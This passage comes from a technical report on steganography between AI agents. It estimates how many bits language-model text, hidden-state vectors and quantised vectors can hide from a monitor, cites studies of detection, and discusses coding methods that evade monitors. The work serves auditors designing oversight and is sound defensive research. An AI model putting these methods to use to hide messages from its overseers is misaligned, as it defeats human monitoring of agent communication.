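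Attempts to detect hidden messages have given results consistent with the proofs. Yan and Murawaki trained classifiers on 5,000 pairs of ordinary texts and texts with hidden messages from each model, and the classifiers were right 48 to 53% of the time. Human judges did no better. A better classifier might succeed, so these results would be weak evidence without the proofs. Timing doesn't help detection either. Wang and colleagues' scheme generated GPT-2 text at 132 tokens per second, compared with 134 for ordinary sampling.

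### What the rates assume

The schemes behind these rates need a secret key that the sender and receiver share and the monitor lacks. Pang and Bai assume that the monitor knows everything else, including the model, the settings and the scheme. In practice, the schemes generate many random-looking numbers from a short key, so they guarantee only that no feasible computation can distinguish texts with hidden messages from ordinary ones. This is slightly weaker than Cachin's zero divergence, but the difference hardly matters to a working monitor.

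Hiding a message does not always require a key. The keyless schemes in *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* also approach the entropy of the source as the text grows. Sokota and colleagues tested a keyless variant for language models in which the hidden message was model-written English. The receiver could then use the predictability of English to recover more of the message, but the security guarantee was weaker.

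The receiver must also be able to compute the same next-token probabilities as the sender, which requires the same model and the same context. In the purchasing example, the ordering agent would need the exact instructions and offers that the first agent had read. Many platforms give each agent its own instructions, and keeping those private makes these schemes harder to use. Private instructions don't prevent agents from using a simpler code that depends only on the words in the message.

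Yan and Murawaki warn that the same model can give slightly different probabilities on different hardware, which may be enough to make the receiver decode the wrong bits. The same text can also sometimes split into tokens in more than one way. Wang and colleagues saw this in 0.7 to 3.8% of texts that hid 64 bits. One remedy that preserves the distribution cut GPT-2's rate from 3.60 bits per token to 2.41 under the same settings. Passing token numbers between agents instead of text removes this ambiguity for the sender, so passing text may be safer.

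Finally, the text must arrive unaltered, because the receiver retraces the sender's choices one by one. Rewriting a message can therefore destroy hidden content even when no monitor could have detected it.

### Predictable text and temperature

In *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length*, Norelli and Bronstein (2025) give the example of a sentence that says Britain was invaded twice by Gaius Julius. Llama-3 assigns a probability of more than 95% to "Caesar" as the next word. If one other word had the remaining 5%, the choice would have an entropy of 0.29 bits, against 1 bit for two equally likely words. A sender that chose the other word half the time would soon stand out. Part numbers, prices and set phrases also leave the writer little choice in much of a business message.

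Temperature is a setting that controls how predictable a model's choices are. The software divides every score by the temperature before it applies the softmax function. A low temperature shifts probability towards the likeliest tokens, and a high one makes the probabilities more even. In the four-token example, the entropy is 1.19 bits at a temperature of 0.5, 1.75 bits at 1 and 1.94 bits at 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the model always picks the likeliest token and the entropy falls to zero.

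At zero temperature, the choice of token doesn't depend on random numbers, so a monitor with the model and the context can check a sentence the same way it checks a cache. A monitor without them gains much less from zero temperature. The auditor must use the temperature at which the agent runs. In the four-token example, an estimate made at temperature 0.5 would be a third too low for an agent that runs at 1.

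Wang and colleagues measured the effect of a related setting, top-p, which limits sampling to the most likely tokens that together reach a chosen share of the probability. With GPT-2, their scheme hid 5.98 bits per token when every token was allowed, 5.16 when the share was 95%, and 3.60 when it was 80%, a 40% drop from the first figure.

Restricting the format can limit hidden information further. If the first agent may answer only "approve", "reject" or "escalate", its reply can hide at most 1.58 bits, or 1.20 bits at the probabilities given earlier. Adding a free-text field for comments would restore most of the channel's capacity.

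Norelli and Bronstein's method ignores predictability. Using an 8-billion-parameter model, they hid a complete text inside another with the same number of tokens. In tests on 85-token Reddit posts, the cover texts were about as probable as real posts but, on average, less probable than the texts they concealed. This was because the hidden text, rather than the model's confidence, determined how often the cover text used the model's most likely word. In one example, the cover text used that word about 40% of the time, even where an ordinary text would almost always have used it. A monitor with a language model can look for this pattern, although some cover texts were probable enough to escape detection.

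### What a model can do by itself

The rates in the table come from programs that take over the sampling step. A model that only writes text can't set the random numbers or calculate its own probabilities exactly, so it has to hide a message by choosing its words deliberately. So far, models do this much less reliably than the programs hide messages through sampling.

*Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (Tailor, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude-Haiku-4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.5-Flash. Each model wrote 2,400 texts, and for each text it received an everyday request, a short private message and one of six encoding rules. The same model then tried to recover the message from its own text, given the rule. Gemini succeeded in 89% of cases, Claude in 59% and GPT in 53%. All three are the smaller, cheaper models in their families, so larger ones may well do better.

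Those success rates depend on both writing and reading the hidden message, so Tailor and colleagues also used a conventional program to check whether each text really contained its message. GPT often failed at the writing. Under one rule, only 17 of its 400 texts placed every letter correctly, mainly because 337 were too short to hold the message. Under a rule based on binary code, Gemini recovered 331 of 400 messages although the checker had found none. Gemini had often represented the digits through patterns in word lengths or first letters, which the rule didn't specify. When the researchers added such patterns to the checker, the share of Gemini's texts with a confirmed message rose from 43% to 71%.

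A monitor that searches for known codes has the same weakness. Even the extended checker could not explain 946 of the 4,821 successful recoveries, not counting 14 others in which the message appeared openly. It also found 168 messages that the models had written correctly but failed to read back. A failed transmission therefore doesn't prove that a text contains no hidden message, because another receiver might read the message.

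Models differed widely in how well they could read hidden messages. From the same 158 texts with messages in the word lengths, Gemini recovered 157 messages, GPT 19 and Claude one. Gemini had written nearly all of the texts, which may have helped it. In another test on 72 texts, GPT reconstructed every message when given the correct symbols, but only 29 when it had to extract the symbols itself. Its difficulty was counting and picking out letters, which a few lines of code would do perfectly.

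A receiver can return the correct message without getting every bit of it from the text. Tailor and colleagues changed single letters of the hidden messages in 58 texts, and Gemini returned the original wording in 44 cases and the altered wording in four. When they replaced the whole message, it returned the new one in 48 of 49 cases. Gemini was evidently reading the texts, but it corrected the result towards a phrase that made sense. One message, "Media molds us", has 12 letters, which could carry up to 56 bits if all letters were equally likely. The text must have conveyed fewer bits than that if the receiver could guess some of the letters.

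*Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy* (Shportko, 2026) gives a rate for a model that follows instructions but has no control over sampling. Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote sentences so that each conveyed one of eight signals, or 3 bits, and a second model call identified the signal correctly 95.7% of the time. After allowing for errors, the rate is about 39 bits per kilobyte of text. At four or five bytes per token, that is less than 0.2 bits per token, under a third of the lowest rate in the table.

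Shportko also argues that hiding a message in a text without changing its meaning must make the text more complex, meaning that the shortest program able to print it becomes longer. If this held generally, monitors could look for the added complexity, but the proof relies on a definition of "same meaning" so strict that each version almost completely determines the other, which leaves no room for a message of useful size. In real language, the same meaning can be worded in many ways, and a hidden message can determine choices that would otherwise be random, without necessarily making the text more complex. In Shportko's experiment, the doctored texts scored higher than paraphrases of them on a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. The experiment didn't compare them with the original sentences, so it doesn't show how much of the difference came from the hidden message.

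The experimenters supplied the code in both studies, so neither shows whether two agents could agree on one without help. Tailor and colleagues mention an earlier framework by Motwani and co-workers (2024) that tests coordination separately from encoding and reading. Coordination matters because a model that writes and reads hidden messages well poses no risk of hidden communication until a second model interprets them the same way. Copies of one model may coordinate more easily because they are likely to make the same unprompted choices, but the recovery rates above don't measure this.

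Which tools the agents have may matter more to an auditor. An agent that can run code and has access to the probabilities of a suitable model can leave the counting and sampling to a program. Tailor and colleagues cite 2026 work by Rippin and co-workers reporting that tool use enables undetectable steganography between language models. For agents with such tools, the entropy of the text is the prudent estimate of how much it can hide. For agents without them, a few bits per sentence is realistic for the models tested so far, but the figure could rise with the next model.

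## Estimating what vector messages can hide

Vectors come without the next-token probabilities used to calculate the entropy of a text, so an auditor has to assume how honest vectors are distributed. The simplest assumption is that every number in a vector follows a bell curve. The auditor can then use information theory to calculate how much a vector can hide, but the answer ranges from about 13 bits to about 27,000, depending on what the sender can do.

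### A Gaussian model of honest vectors

Suppose the first agent reports on offer B with one vector of 4,096 numbers, each drawn independently from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean zero and variance s². To hide a message, the sender adds a small signal to every number. The signal has variance P, called its power. (From here on, P stands for power, not the cover distribution.) The signal looks like Gaussian noise to anyone without the key, so the monitor has to tell numbers with variance s² from numbers with variance s² + P.

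Let ρ be the ratio P/s². At a value x, the logarithm of the honest density divided by the doctored density is

½ ln(1 + ρ) − (x²/2s²) × ρ/(1 + ρ)

The divergence is the average of this expression over honest numbers, for which x² averages s²:

D = ½ [ln(1 + ρ) − ρ/(1 + ρ)] ≈ ρ²/4 nats per number

The terms proportional to ρ cancel, so halving the signal's power cuts the divergence to a quarter. *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) derives the same expression for radio signals hidden in noise.

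The divergences of independent numbers add up. A total of 0.02 nats, which keeps the monitor's accuracy to 55% at most, therefore gives

4,096 × ρ²/4 = 0.02, so ρ ≈ 0.0044

The signal's typical size is the square root of that ratio, or about 6.6% of the typical size of an honest number.

A simple monitor that squares the 4,096 numbers and adds them up comes close to the 55% limit. For vectors with no hidden signal, the sum averages 4,096 s², with a standard deviation of about 90 s². The signal raises the average by 18 s², a fifth of a standard deviation. With a threshold halfway between the two averages, the monitor is right 54% of the time.

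### Thirteen bits or eleven thousand

The number of bits the receiver can extract depends on the noise that obscures the signal. If that noise is Gaussian with variance N, the limit is

½ log₂(1 + P/N) bits per number

This follows from the entropy of a Gaussian with variance v, which is ½ log₂(2πev). The information that gets through is the entropy of the received number, which has variance P + N, minus the entropy of the noise, which has variance N.

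Consider first a receiver that can't separate the honest content from the signal. The content then acts as noise, and N is about s². The rate is 0.0032 bits per number, or about 13 bits for the whole vector. Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues (2026), in *Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information*, give a general formula for weak signals, with n numbers and a total divergence of δ:

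hidden bits ≈ (s²/N) × √(δn) / ln 2

With N = s², the formula gives 13.06 bits, roughly what 20 tokens could hide at 0.67 bits per token, the lowest rate measured for chat models. In principle, that is enough to identify one of 8,192 options. But these formulas describe long messages, and a practical code for such a short message would deliver fewer bits or make more errors. *Covert Capacity of AWGN Channels under Average Error Probability* (2025) shows that a sender can hide slightly more by letting some messages fail.

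The vector can hide far more if the sender can prevent its own content from interfering with the signal. N is then only the real noise, such as numerical differences between machines or rounding error from quantisation. Suppose N is s²/10,000, so that a typical error is 1% of the size of an honest number. P/N is then 44, the rate is 2.75 bits per number, and the vector can hide about 11,300 bits. An auditor should use the logarithmic formula, because the formula from Ahmadi and colleagues holds only when the signal is weak compared with the receiver's noise. In this example, their formula would give about 130,000 bits.

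Receiving models may be unable to read that much. The most that Llama-3.1-8B read from one optimised vector was 4,866 bits, and this measured limit is the better guide to what a vector can hide unless the receiving agent can run a program on the raw numbers.

### Costa's theorem

Max Costa's "Writing on Dirty Paper" (1983) justifies leaving the honest content out of N. In the paper's analogy, a writer has a sheet covered in dirt spots that the reader can't tell from ink. Costa proved that a writer who can see the spots beforehand can convey as much as on a clean sheet, using no more ink. Many different patterns stand for each message, and the writer picks one that suits the dirt already on the page rather than trying to cover it.

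Let S be the honest content, X the added signal and Z the real noise, so that the receiver gets Y = X + S + Z. The sender chooses a pattern W to suit both the message and the content. An earlier theorem by Gel'fand and Pinsker gives the achievable rate as

I(W;Y) − I(W;S)

The first term measures how much the receiver learns about the pattern, and the second measures how much of the pattern the sender used to match the content.

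Costa set W = X + αS, with α = P/(P + N). Someone who knows S is uncertain only about X, which has variance P. Someone who knows Y is left with the error W − αY = (1 − α)X − αZ. This error is independent of Y and has variance PN/(P + N). The rate is half the logarithm of the ratio between the two variances:

½ log₂(P ÷ PN/(P + N)) = ½ log₂(1 + P/N)

The result does not depend on how large the content is. *Learning to Write on Dirty Paper* (Özyılkan, Ülger and Erkip, 2025) summarises later work that extended the result to content with any distribution, as long as the noise is Gaussian. The sender must know the content before it starts coding, as an agent does when it has just computed its own vector.

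The theorem shows that good codes exist but doesn't provide an efficient one. Özyılkan and colleagues tested whether neural networks could learn this kind of coding. They trained a small sender network and a small receiver network together, with interference 30 times as strong as the noise, and gave the networks no statistics about either. The pair learned a repeating pattern much like the ones engineers had designed by hand, and made fewer errors than those designs when the signal was weak.

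The networks handled only one or two numbers at a time, far fewer than 4,096, and each message was one of two or four symbols. They learned the regular pattern only when built with wave-shaped activation functions, which suit repeating patterns. With a more common activation function, the receiver's pattern was irregular and the sender needed about 50% more power to reach the same error rate. So an operator who trains a sender and receiver together could plausibly end up with such a code, but the experiment is no evidence that ordinary language models use one.

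### The square-root law

Each extra vector gives the sender more room to hide bits but also gives the monitor more evidence. If n numbers must share a total divergence of 0.02 nats, then ρ = 2√(0.02/n), so the signal must get weaker as the log gets longer. When the signal is also weak compared with the receiver's noise, the bits per number shrink in proportion to 1/√n. The total number of hidden bits then grows in proportion to √n (the square-root law), so a hundred times as many vectors hide only ten times as many bits.

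The monitor that adds up squares shows why. Over n numbers, the random variation in its sum grows with √n, while a signal of constant power raises the sum in proportion to n, so the signal eventually stands out. Bash and colleagues proved that a sender who tries to send more than the law allows will either almost surely be caught or leave the receiver unable to decode the message reliably.

| Vectors in the log | Hidden bits if the content acts as noise | Hidden bits if the sender codes around the content | Monitor's accuracy if the sender doesn't reduce its power |
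|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 11,300 | 54% |
| 100 | 131 | 499,000 | 84% |
| 10,000 | 1,306 | 10.8 million | nearly 100% |

A sender that codes around its content does much better at first, because its signal is far stronger than the real noise and lowering the power loses little hidden information. The first hundredfold increase in vectors multiplies its total by 44, and the next by 22. The factor approaches ten only after several thousand vectors, when the signal is weaker than the real noise. An auditor therefore can't rely on the square-root law to limit such a sender in a short log.

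Outside radio, Ker conjectured the law in 2005 for messages spread over many files, such as images, and proved a first version in 2006, as he describes in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (2010). *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (2008) adapted it to single images and tested it with three real hiding methods. In *Empirical Validation of the Square Root Law of Steganography* (2019), Vlasov repeated the experiments on two large image collections with newer hiding and detection methods, and the law still appeared to hold. The results fitted √n × log n slightly better than √n, as theory predicts when the image reaches the receiver without noise.

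### A sender that controls the whole vector

Ker's proof assumes that doctored messages have a different distribution from honest ones. If the two distributions are identical, a longer log gives the monitor no more evidence, and the number of bits the sender can hide grows in proportion to the log's length. The standard example is sampled text, where the sender has the exact probabilities of honest text and can reproduce them. At 0.67 bits per token, the sender could hide about 13,400 bits in 20,000 tokens. Under the square-root law, the sender would hide about 410 bits in a thousand vectors.

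The rule that applies to vectors depends on how much of the vector the sender controls. *Hiding Information in Noise* (Bash, Goeckel and colleagues, 2015) explains that a radio sender can only add to the noise at the monitor's antenna, because it doesn't control that noise. Someone who hides a message in a file can replace part of the file. An agent that writes its own vector can likewise change the honest content as well as add to it.

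Lee, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Covert Communication with Channel-State Information at the Transmitter*, calculated what this is worth. In their model, the sender scales its content down by a small fraction γ. The content's variance falls to (1 − γ)²s², and the signal makes up the difference:

P = s² − (1 − γ)²s²

The total variance is s² again. Lee and colleagues prove that the divergence over the whole log can then tend to zero while the hidden bits grow in proportion to the log's length. If the sender codes around the remaining content, the rate is again ½ log₂(1 + P/N). The table applies their formulas to one vector, with real noise of s²/10,000. The second column gives the average squared change to a number as a share of s².

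| Content scaled down by | Size of the change | Hidden bits if the content acts as noise | Hidden bits if the sender codes around the content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22% | 0.44% | 13 | 11,300 |
| 0.5% | 1% | 30 | 13,600 |
| 5% | 10% | about 300 | 20,300 |
| 100% | 200% | 27,200 | 27,200 |

The first row matches the earlier estimates, except that the divergence is now close to zero instead of 0.02 nats. So neither 13 nor 11,300 bits is a detection limit for a sender that can rescale its content. Such a sender is limited by how far it can alter the vector before the receiver gets worse at its ordinary work. In the last row, nothing remains of the report on offer B. The auditor would have to find the tolerable change by experiment, for example by adding increasingly strong random noise to vectors that carry no hidden message and measuring the receiver's accuracy.

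The sender and receiver need a shared key in this model, but if the monitor's view is noisier than the receiver's, they can do without one.

The honest content must also be unpredictable to the monitor, because the hidden signal replaces some of the content's variation. *Covert Communication via Action-Dependent States* (2025) shows that, in a related Gaussian model, the covert capacity falls to zero when the sender has no such randomness to exploit. If the monitor can recompute the vector, the sender has almost none.

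In some systems, a sender can also imitate vectors exactly. Image generators start from random Gaussian numbers, and *Provably Secure Covert Messaging Using Image-based Diffusion Processes* (2025) proves that these numbers can carry messages without any change that a feasible test could detect. The distribution of these numbers is known because the software draws them from it, but a sender of hidden states has no formula for the distribution it would have to imitate.

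*Perfectly Secure Steganography* proves that information can be hidden with perfect security at a constant rate, even with a limit on how far each message may depart from the original, if the samples are drawn independently from the same distribution. The proof uses a secret reordering of the samples, which doesn't change the statistics of such data. It doesn't directly apply to hidden states, because each position in a hidden state has its own typical values and its own relation to the other positions.

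### Where real hidden states depart from the model

The Gaussian model greatly overestimates how random an honest vector is. With a noise variance of s²/10,000, it allows 27,200 bits of distinguishable variation in 4,096 numbers. But a hidden state can't have more entropy than the tokens it was computed from, and a 300-token passage at 3.6 bits per token has only about 1,100 bits. A vector that summarises such a passage therefore can't hide more than about 1,100 bits with perfect security, apart from any contribution from numerical noise. To enforce this limit, a monitor would need the probability of every possible passage and the vector for each. Actual monitors have much less information, so they may miss vectors that no honest text would produce.

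The numbers in a real vector also don't vary independently or by equal amounts. If half the directions in the 4,096-dimensional space had only a hundredth of the assumed variance, a signal spread evenly over all directions would produce about 61 nats of divergence instead of 0.02. A monitor that knew the variances would detect it almost every time. A careful sender would put less power where honest vectors vary little. Ahmadi and colleagues show that if the receiver's noise is the same in every direction, the best power for a weak signal in each direction is proportional to the square of the honest variance there. If honest vectors vary in only 400 directions and the signal has to stay within them, the 13 bits shrink to about four.

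The shape of the distribution matters less than its spread. Bouette, Luzzi and Wang (2024), in *Covert Communication Over Additive-Noise Channels*, studied noise that isn't Gaussian but is the same for receiver and monitor, as when honest content hides the signal from both. Growth is still limited to the square root, and the total is at most

√(2 × Var[ln p(Z)] × δn) nats

where p is the probability density of the noise Z. For Gaussian noise the variance in the formula is ½, which gives the same 13 bits as before. For the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, the variance is 1 and the limit rises to about 18 bits. For uniform noise it is zero, because any added signal sometimes pushes a number outside the range of honest values, and one such number exposes the sender.

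A larger risk is that the monitor doesn't know s². The typical size of honest vectors probably changes with the topic and length of the text, so the monitor may be unsure of the variance for any particular message. If it can't rule out an honest variance 1% higher than expected, the sender can use 1% of s² as signal power in every vector. With the content acting as noise, this hides about 29 bits per vector, and that rate doesn't fall as the log gets longer. A hundred vectors could then hide 2,900 bits instead of 131. Lee and colleagues cite several studies in which the square-root law doesn't hold under this kind of uncertainty.

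A sender can hide less when the monitor predicts the honest content well. In the model by Ahmadi and colleagues, the monitor subtracts its best prediction of that content and tests what is left, so the s² that limits the signal is the variance of the prediction error. If the monitor can predict 99% of the variance, a sender that only adds a signal must cut the signal's power by a factor of 100. Even a sender that codes around its content can hide only about 1,100 bits per vector, instead of 11,300. The auditor should therefore measure the monitor's prediction error as well as the spread of the vectors.

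The noise N is uncertain too. When the signal is much stronger than the noise, halving the typical error adds about one bit per number, or 4,096 bits per vector. With no noise, the formula gives an infinite capacity, and only the number format limits how much a vector can carry.

### A test on image-model latents

The trade-off between reading and detection has been easier to measure in image models. In *When Do Covert Channels Emerge?* (2026), Ge-Wang, Nagar and Yang studied two agents that exchange images and share an autoencoder. This network compresses an image into a grid of numbers, called latents, and turns the grid back into an image. A program slightly changed some of the sender's latents and converted the grid into an ordinary-looking image. The receiving side compressed the image again and looked for the changes. An early version of the work, *PatchSteg* (2026), mostly used grids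 of 4 × 32 × 32 numbers, or 4,096 in total.

*PatchSteg* scored its detectors by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random doctored image above a random clean one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Strength of the change | How well the receiver read the bits | AUC of a simple detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unreliably | 0.44 |
| 2 | 75% correct at random positions, 100% at selected positions in a patterned image | 0.68 |
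| 5 | 100% correct | 0.93 |

These results show the expected pattern, but the detection scores are rough. They come from 30 images of each kind, and another test with 15 pairs gave a score of 0.35 for strength 2. A more detailed detector using 46 measurements of the latents separated clean and doctored images perfectly at strengths 2 and 5, so strength 2 had seemed safe largely because the simple detector was weak.

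The later tests covered three image collections and three autoencoders, and the receiver recovered more than 97% of the bits at strength 2. *When Do Covert Channels Emerge?* reports that monitors that saw only the pixels reached an AUC of 0.61, while monitors that could compare the image with a reference reached 1.00. The receiver in *PatchSteg* also needed a reference, because it subtracted the latents of the clean image before reading the bits, and a real receiver often wouldn't have that image.

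*PatchSteg* also tested a variant that imitated the distribution of each latent channel. The simple detector scored 0.44 against it on six images, and the receiver still read 90% of the bits. The 46-measurement detector reached 0.875 when trained on this variant. This suggests that whole images can still look different statistically when the distributions of single numbers match, although the samples are too small to be sure.

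The image's content mattered as much as strength. Even at strength 5, the receiver got only 55% of the bits right in an image with a smooth colour gradient. Ge-Wang, Nagar and Yang report in a companion paper, *Round-Trip Latent Geometry in Diffusion VAEs Enables Covert Channels*, that how well a change survives varies widely with its position and the image. An average capacity can therefore obscure large differences between messages.

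The experiment is only weak evidence of how many bits a language model's hidden state could hide. It changed a few positions strongly, by about 2.3 standard deviations at strength 2, whereas the Gaussian calculation spreads a weak signal over every number. The image latents were also converted to a picture and back, while agents can pass hidden states directly. A program wrote and read the bits, so the results don't show whether a model would respond to them.

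These latents were not Gaussian, even though the autoencoder's training pushes them towards a Gaussian distribution. One channel had a kurtosis (a measure of how heavy the tails are) of about 81, compared with 3 for a Gaussian. Ordinary language-model training does not push hidden states towards a Gaussian distribution, so an auditor has even less reason to assume that they are Gaussian without measuring them.

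## Choosing a quantiser and working out what it caps

The platform that carries messages between the two purchasing agents could round every vector before passing it on, using a quantiser, a rule that replaces each vector with one from a finite set. A smaller set leaves less room for hidden content but gives the receiver a less accurate copy of the report on offer B. Rate-distortion theory, Claude Shannon's theory of lossy compression, describes the best possible trade-off.

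### Rate and distortion

The rate is the number of bits the quantiser spends, and the distortion is the average error, usually the average squared difference between the original and the copy. The rate-distortion function gives the lowest rate that can keep the distortion down to D:

R(D) = min I(X;X̂), over all copies X̂ whose average squared error is at most D

For a Gaussian number with variance s², the function is

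R(D) = ½ log₂(s²/D), or equivalently D = s²/4ᴿ

The proof again uses the entropy of a Gaussian, which is ½ log₂(2πes²) for the original number. Given the copy, only the error is uncertain, and an error with average square D has an entropy of at most ½ log₂(2πeD). The copy must therefore carry at least the difference, which is ½ log₂(s²/D) bits. Each extra bit per number divides the squared error by four and so halves the typical error.

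Practical quantisers come fairly close to this limit. *TurboQuant* (Zandieh, Daliri and colleagues, 2025) rotates a vector at random, which makes its numbers nearly Gaussian and nearly independent, and then rounds each number separately. The squared error is 36% of the variance at 1 bit per number (the theoretical minimum is 25%), 11.7% at 2 bits (minimum 6.3%), 3% at 3 bits (1.6%) and 0.9% at 4 bits (0.4%). Rounding the numbers separately therefore wastes at most about 0.6 bits per number.

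### Types of quantiser and their caps

Scalar quantisation rounds each number separately. *PolyKV* (2026) lists the eight allowed values of a 3-bit quantiser for Gaussian numbers with a standard deviation of 1: ±0.245, ±0.756, ±1.344 and ±2.152. This quantiser rounds 0.9 to 0.756. At 3 bits per number, a vector of 4,096 numbers can carry at most 12,288 bits.

The nominal precision can understate the ceiling. *Coordinated Mixed-Precision KV Cache Quantization for Efficient LLM-based Multi-agent Systems* (Huang, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes a method that divides a cache into groups of 32 numbers and stores a scale and an offset with each group. If the scale and the offset took 16 bits each, they would add one bit per number, so a nominally 2-bit cache would use 3 bits per number. The method also leaves the latest 128 tokens unrounded. That makes sense for saving memory, but in Llama-3.1-8B's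 cache those 128 positions alone have a ceiling of 134 million bits.

A learned codebook is a table of whole vectors. The usual way to build one is to collect many vectors that carry no hidden message, sort them into clusters and store the average of each cluster. The platform then replaces each new vector with the nearest entry. A codebook with K entries caps the message at log₂ K bits per vector. With 65,536 entries, the receiver still gets 4,096 numbers, but they can form only 65,536 different vectors, so the cap is 16 bits, about one bit less than a token from Llama-3.1-8B's vocabulary can carry.

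Such a small codebook preserves very little of an arbitrary vector. If the 4,096 numbers were independent and Gaussian, a 16-bit code would leave at least 99.5% of the squared error. A single codebook is therefore useful only if honest vectors lie close to a limited number of typical ones. Input embeddings of tokens meet this condition exactly, because the model has one per vocabulary entry. The designer would have to test whether hidden states meet it too.

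Several codebooks together give a more accurate copy of the vector than one codebook of the same size does. In product quantisation, the platform cuts the vector into pieces and looks up each piece in its own codebook. Choosing one of 65,536 entries conveys at most 16 bits, so eight codebooks of that size allow at most 8 × 16 = 128 bits per vector. In residual quantisation, each codebook encodes the error left by the previous one, and the bits add up in the same way.

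In finite scalar quantisation, a trained network first reduces the vector to a few numbers, and the quantiser rounds each number to one of several fixed levels. Six numbers with 8, 8, 8, 5, 5 and 5 levels have 64,000 combinations, which caps the information at 15.97 bits per vector. This is almost the same cap as for the large codebook, but there is no table of vectors to learn.

| Quantiser | Example | Most bits per vector |
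|---|---|---|
| Scalar rounding | 4,096 numbers at 4 bits each | 16,384 |
| Scalar rounding | 4,096 numbers at 1 bit each | 4,096 |
| Codebooks side by side | 64 codebooks of 256 entries | 512 |
| Codebooks side by side | 8 codebooks of 65,536 entries | 128 |
| One learned codebook | 65,536 entries | 16 |
| Finite scalar quantisation | 6 numbers with 5 or 8 levels | 15.97 |

These figures are for one vector. A message of 300 vectors from the 65,536-entry codebook can hold 4,800 bits, and if the sender may choose any length up to 300, that choice can carry up to 8 more bits.

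### One cap for ordinary and hidden content

A cap on the number of possible messages holds however clever the sender is. Let M be the hidden message, X the sender's vector, Q the rounded vector and Y whatever the receiver makes of it. Each depends on M only through the one before. The data-processing inequality states that information about M can't increase along such a chain:

I(M;Y) ≤ I(M;Q) ≤ I(M;X)

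To prove the second step, we can split the information that X and Q together give about M in two ways:

I(M;X) + I(M;Q|X) = I(M;Q) + I(M;X|Q)

The platform computes Q from X alone, so Q adds no information about M once X is known, and the second term is zero. The last term can't be negative, so I(M;Q) is at most I(M;X). The same argument proves the first step. I(M;Q) also can't exceed the entropy of Q, which is at most log₂ K, so the receiver learns at most log₂ K bits about the hidden message, even with a secret key or joint training.

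The same limit covers the ordinary content, O:

I(O;Q) + I(M;Q|O) ≤ log₂ K

Suppose the first agent has to name one of eight equally likely suppliers, which takes 3 bits. A 65,536-entry codebook leaves up to 13 bits for hidden content, enough to pick out one of 8,192 options. A codebook with eight entries, one per supplier, would leave none. The agent could still name the wrong supplier, but the monitor could check its choice against the offers.

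The inequality limits only the sum of ordinary and hidden information, and it reserves no capacity for the ordinary part. If a designer lowers the cap until the receiver's work begins to suffer, no spare capacity is left, but a sender can still fit in a hidden message by doing its ordinary job slightly worse.

The cap also depends on who does the rounding. If the sender rounds its own vector and transmits the result as 16-bit numbers, it can send values that differ from the allowed ones in the last digits. The platform should therefore do the rounding itself, or accept only a codebook index and look up the vector in its own copy of the codebook.

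### Rounding error as noise

The cap from scalar rounding is often too high to be of much use, since Llama-3.1-8B recovered at most about 1.2 bits per number from an optimised vector. Rounding might still destroy a weak hidden signal, and the Gaussian example gives a first estimate of how much of the signal would be lost.

In that example, the sender adds a signal with power P = 0.0044 s² to 4,096 numbers and codes around its own content, which lets it hide about 11,300 bits when the only noise comes from differences between machines. Suppose the platform now rounds each number to b bits, and the rounding error acts as Gaussian noise. At best, its variance is N = s²/4ᵇ. At 4 bits, P/N is 1.13, and

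4,096 × ½ log₂(1 + 1.13) ≈ 2,200 bits

The table also shows the result with the larger errors that Zandieh and colleagues report for rounding numbers separately.

| Bits per number | Most bits per vector | Hidden bits with the smallest possible error | Hidden bits with the error of separate rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16,384 | 2,200 | 1,200 |
| 3 | 12,288 | 740 | 410 |
| 2 | 8,192 | 200 | 110 |
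| 1 | 4,096 | 52 | 36 |

Rounding error isn't random. A sender that knows a number and the rounding rule can calculate the error in advance and avoid it, so this estimate doesn't show that rounding is a strong defence or that a crude quantiser is safer than a good one.

### A sender that chooses its own cells

The values that a quantiser rounds to the same result form a cell. *Quantization Index Modulation* (Chen and Wornell, 2001) describes how a sender can hide information in the choice of cell. The paper is about watermarks, which are marks hidden in recordings and pictures to identify the owner. The allowed values form two interleaved sets, one standing for zero and the other for one. The sender moves each number to the nearest value in the set for the bit being sent, and the receiver only has to check which set the value belongs to. The content doesn't interfere with the message, because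 every number has a value from each set nearby.

This makes a large difference when the content is much stronger than the noise. Chen and Wornell calculate that when the content is 1,000 times as strong as the noise, the method improves the signal-to-noise ratio about 760-fold over simply adding a signal.

If a platform rounds vectors in a known way, its allowed values supply the two sets. A number that already has an allowed value passes through the quantiser unchanged, so the sender can decide what comes out, but the sender's ordinary content is copied less accurately. *Reversible Quantization Index Modulation for Static Deep Neural Network Watermarking* (2023) gives the basic scheme's rate as about 1 bit per number and its average squared error as a twelfth of the squared spacing within a set. That spacing is twice the spacing of the full set of values, so the average squared error is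 four times that of ordinary rounding.

Losing one bit of precision would quadruple the error. At 4 bits per number, the sender can therefore send its ordinary content at 3-bit precision along with 4,096 hidden bits, rather than the 2,200 in the table. The total is still 16,384 bits. The altered vectors would be slightly more spread out than unaltered ones, which a monitor might notice, but a sender that can scale down its content can correct for this.

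The estimate fails more badly at 1 bit per number, where only the sign of each number survives. Gel'fand and Pinsker's formula gives the rate as I(W;Y) − I(W;S), where S is the honest content. If the rounded output Y arrives without errors, the sender can use Y itself as the pattern W, and the formula becomes

H(Y) − I(Y;S) = H(Y|S)

The sender still has some freedom to choose the output once its content is fixed. Suppose the mean squared change it makes to its numbers before rounding can be at most 0.0044 s². It can then choose the sign of every number within about 0.33 s of zero. About a quarter of all numbers are that close, so the vector can hide about 1,000 bits instead of 52. A monitor that sees only the rounded vector finds plus and minus signs equally often, as it would in vectors with no hidden message.

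The formula assumes long, well-designed codes. For a channel with Gaussian noise, Chen and Wornell show that a refined version of their method reaches Costa's limit, while a simple version without error correction needs about 23 times the ideal power to achieve a low error rate. Using practical codes with the refinement reduces that to about six times. An auditor can expect a real sender to fall short of the theoretical figures, but the method would still be usable.

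### Dither that the sender doesn't know

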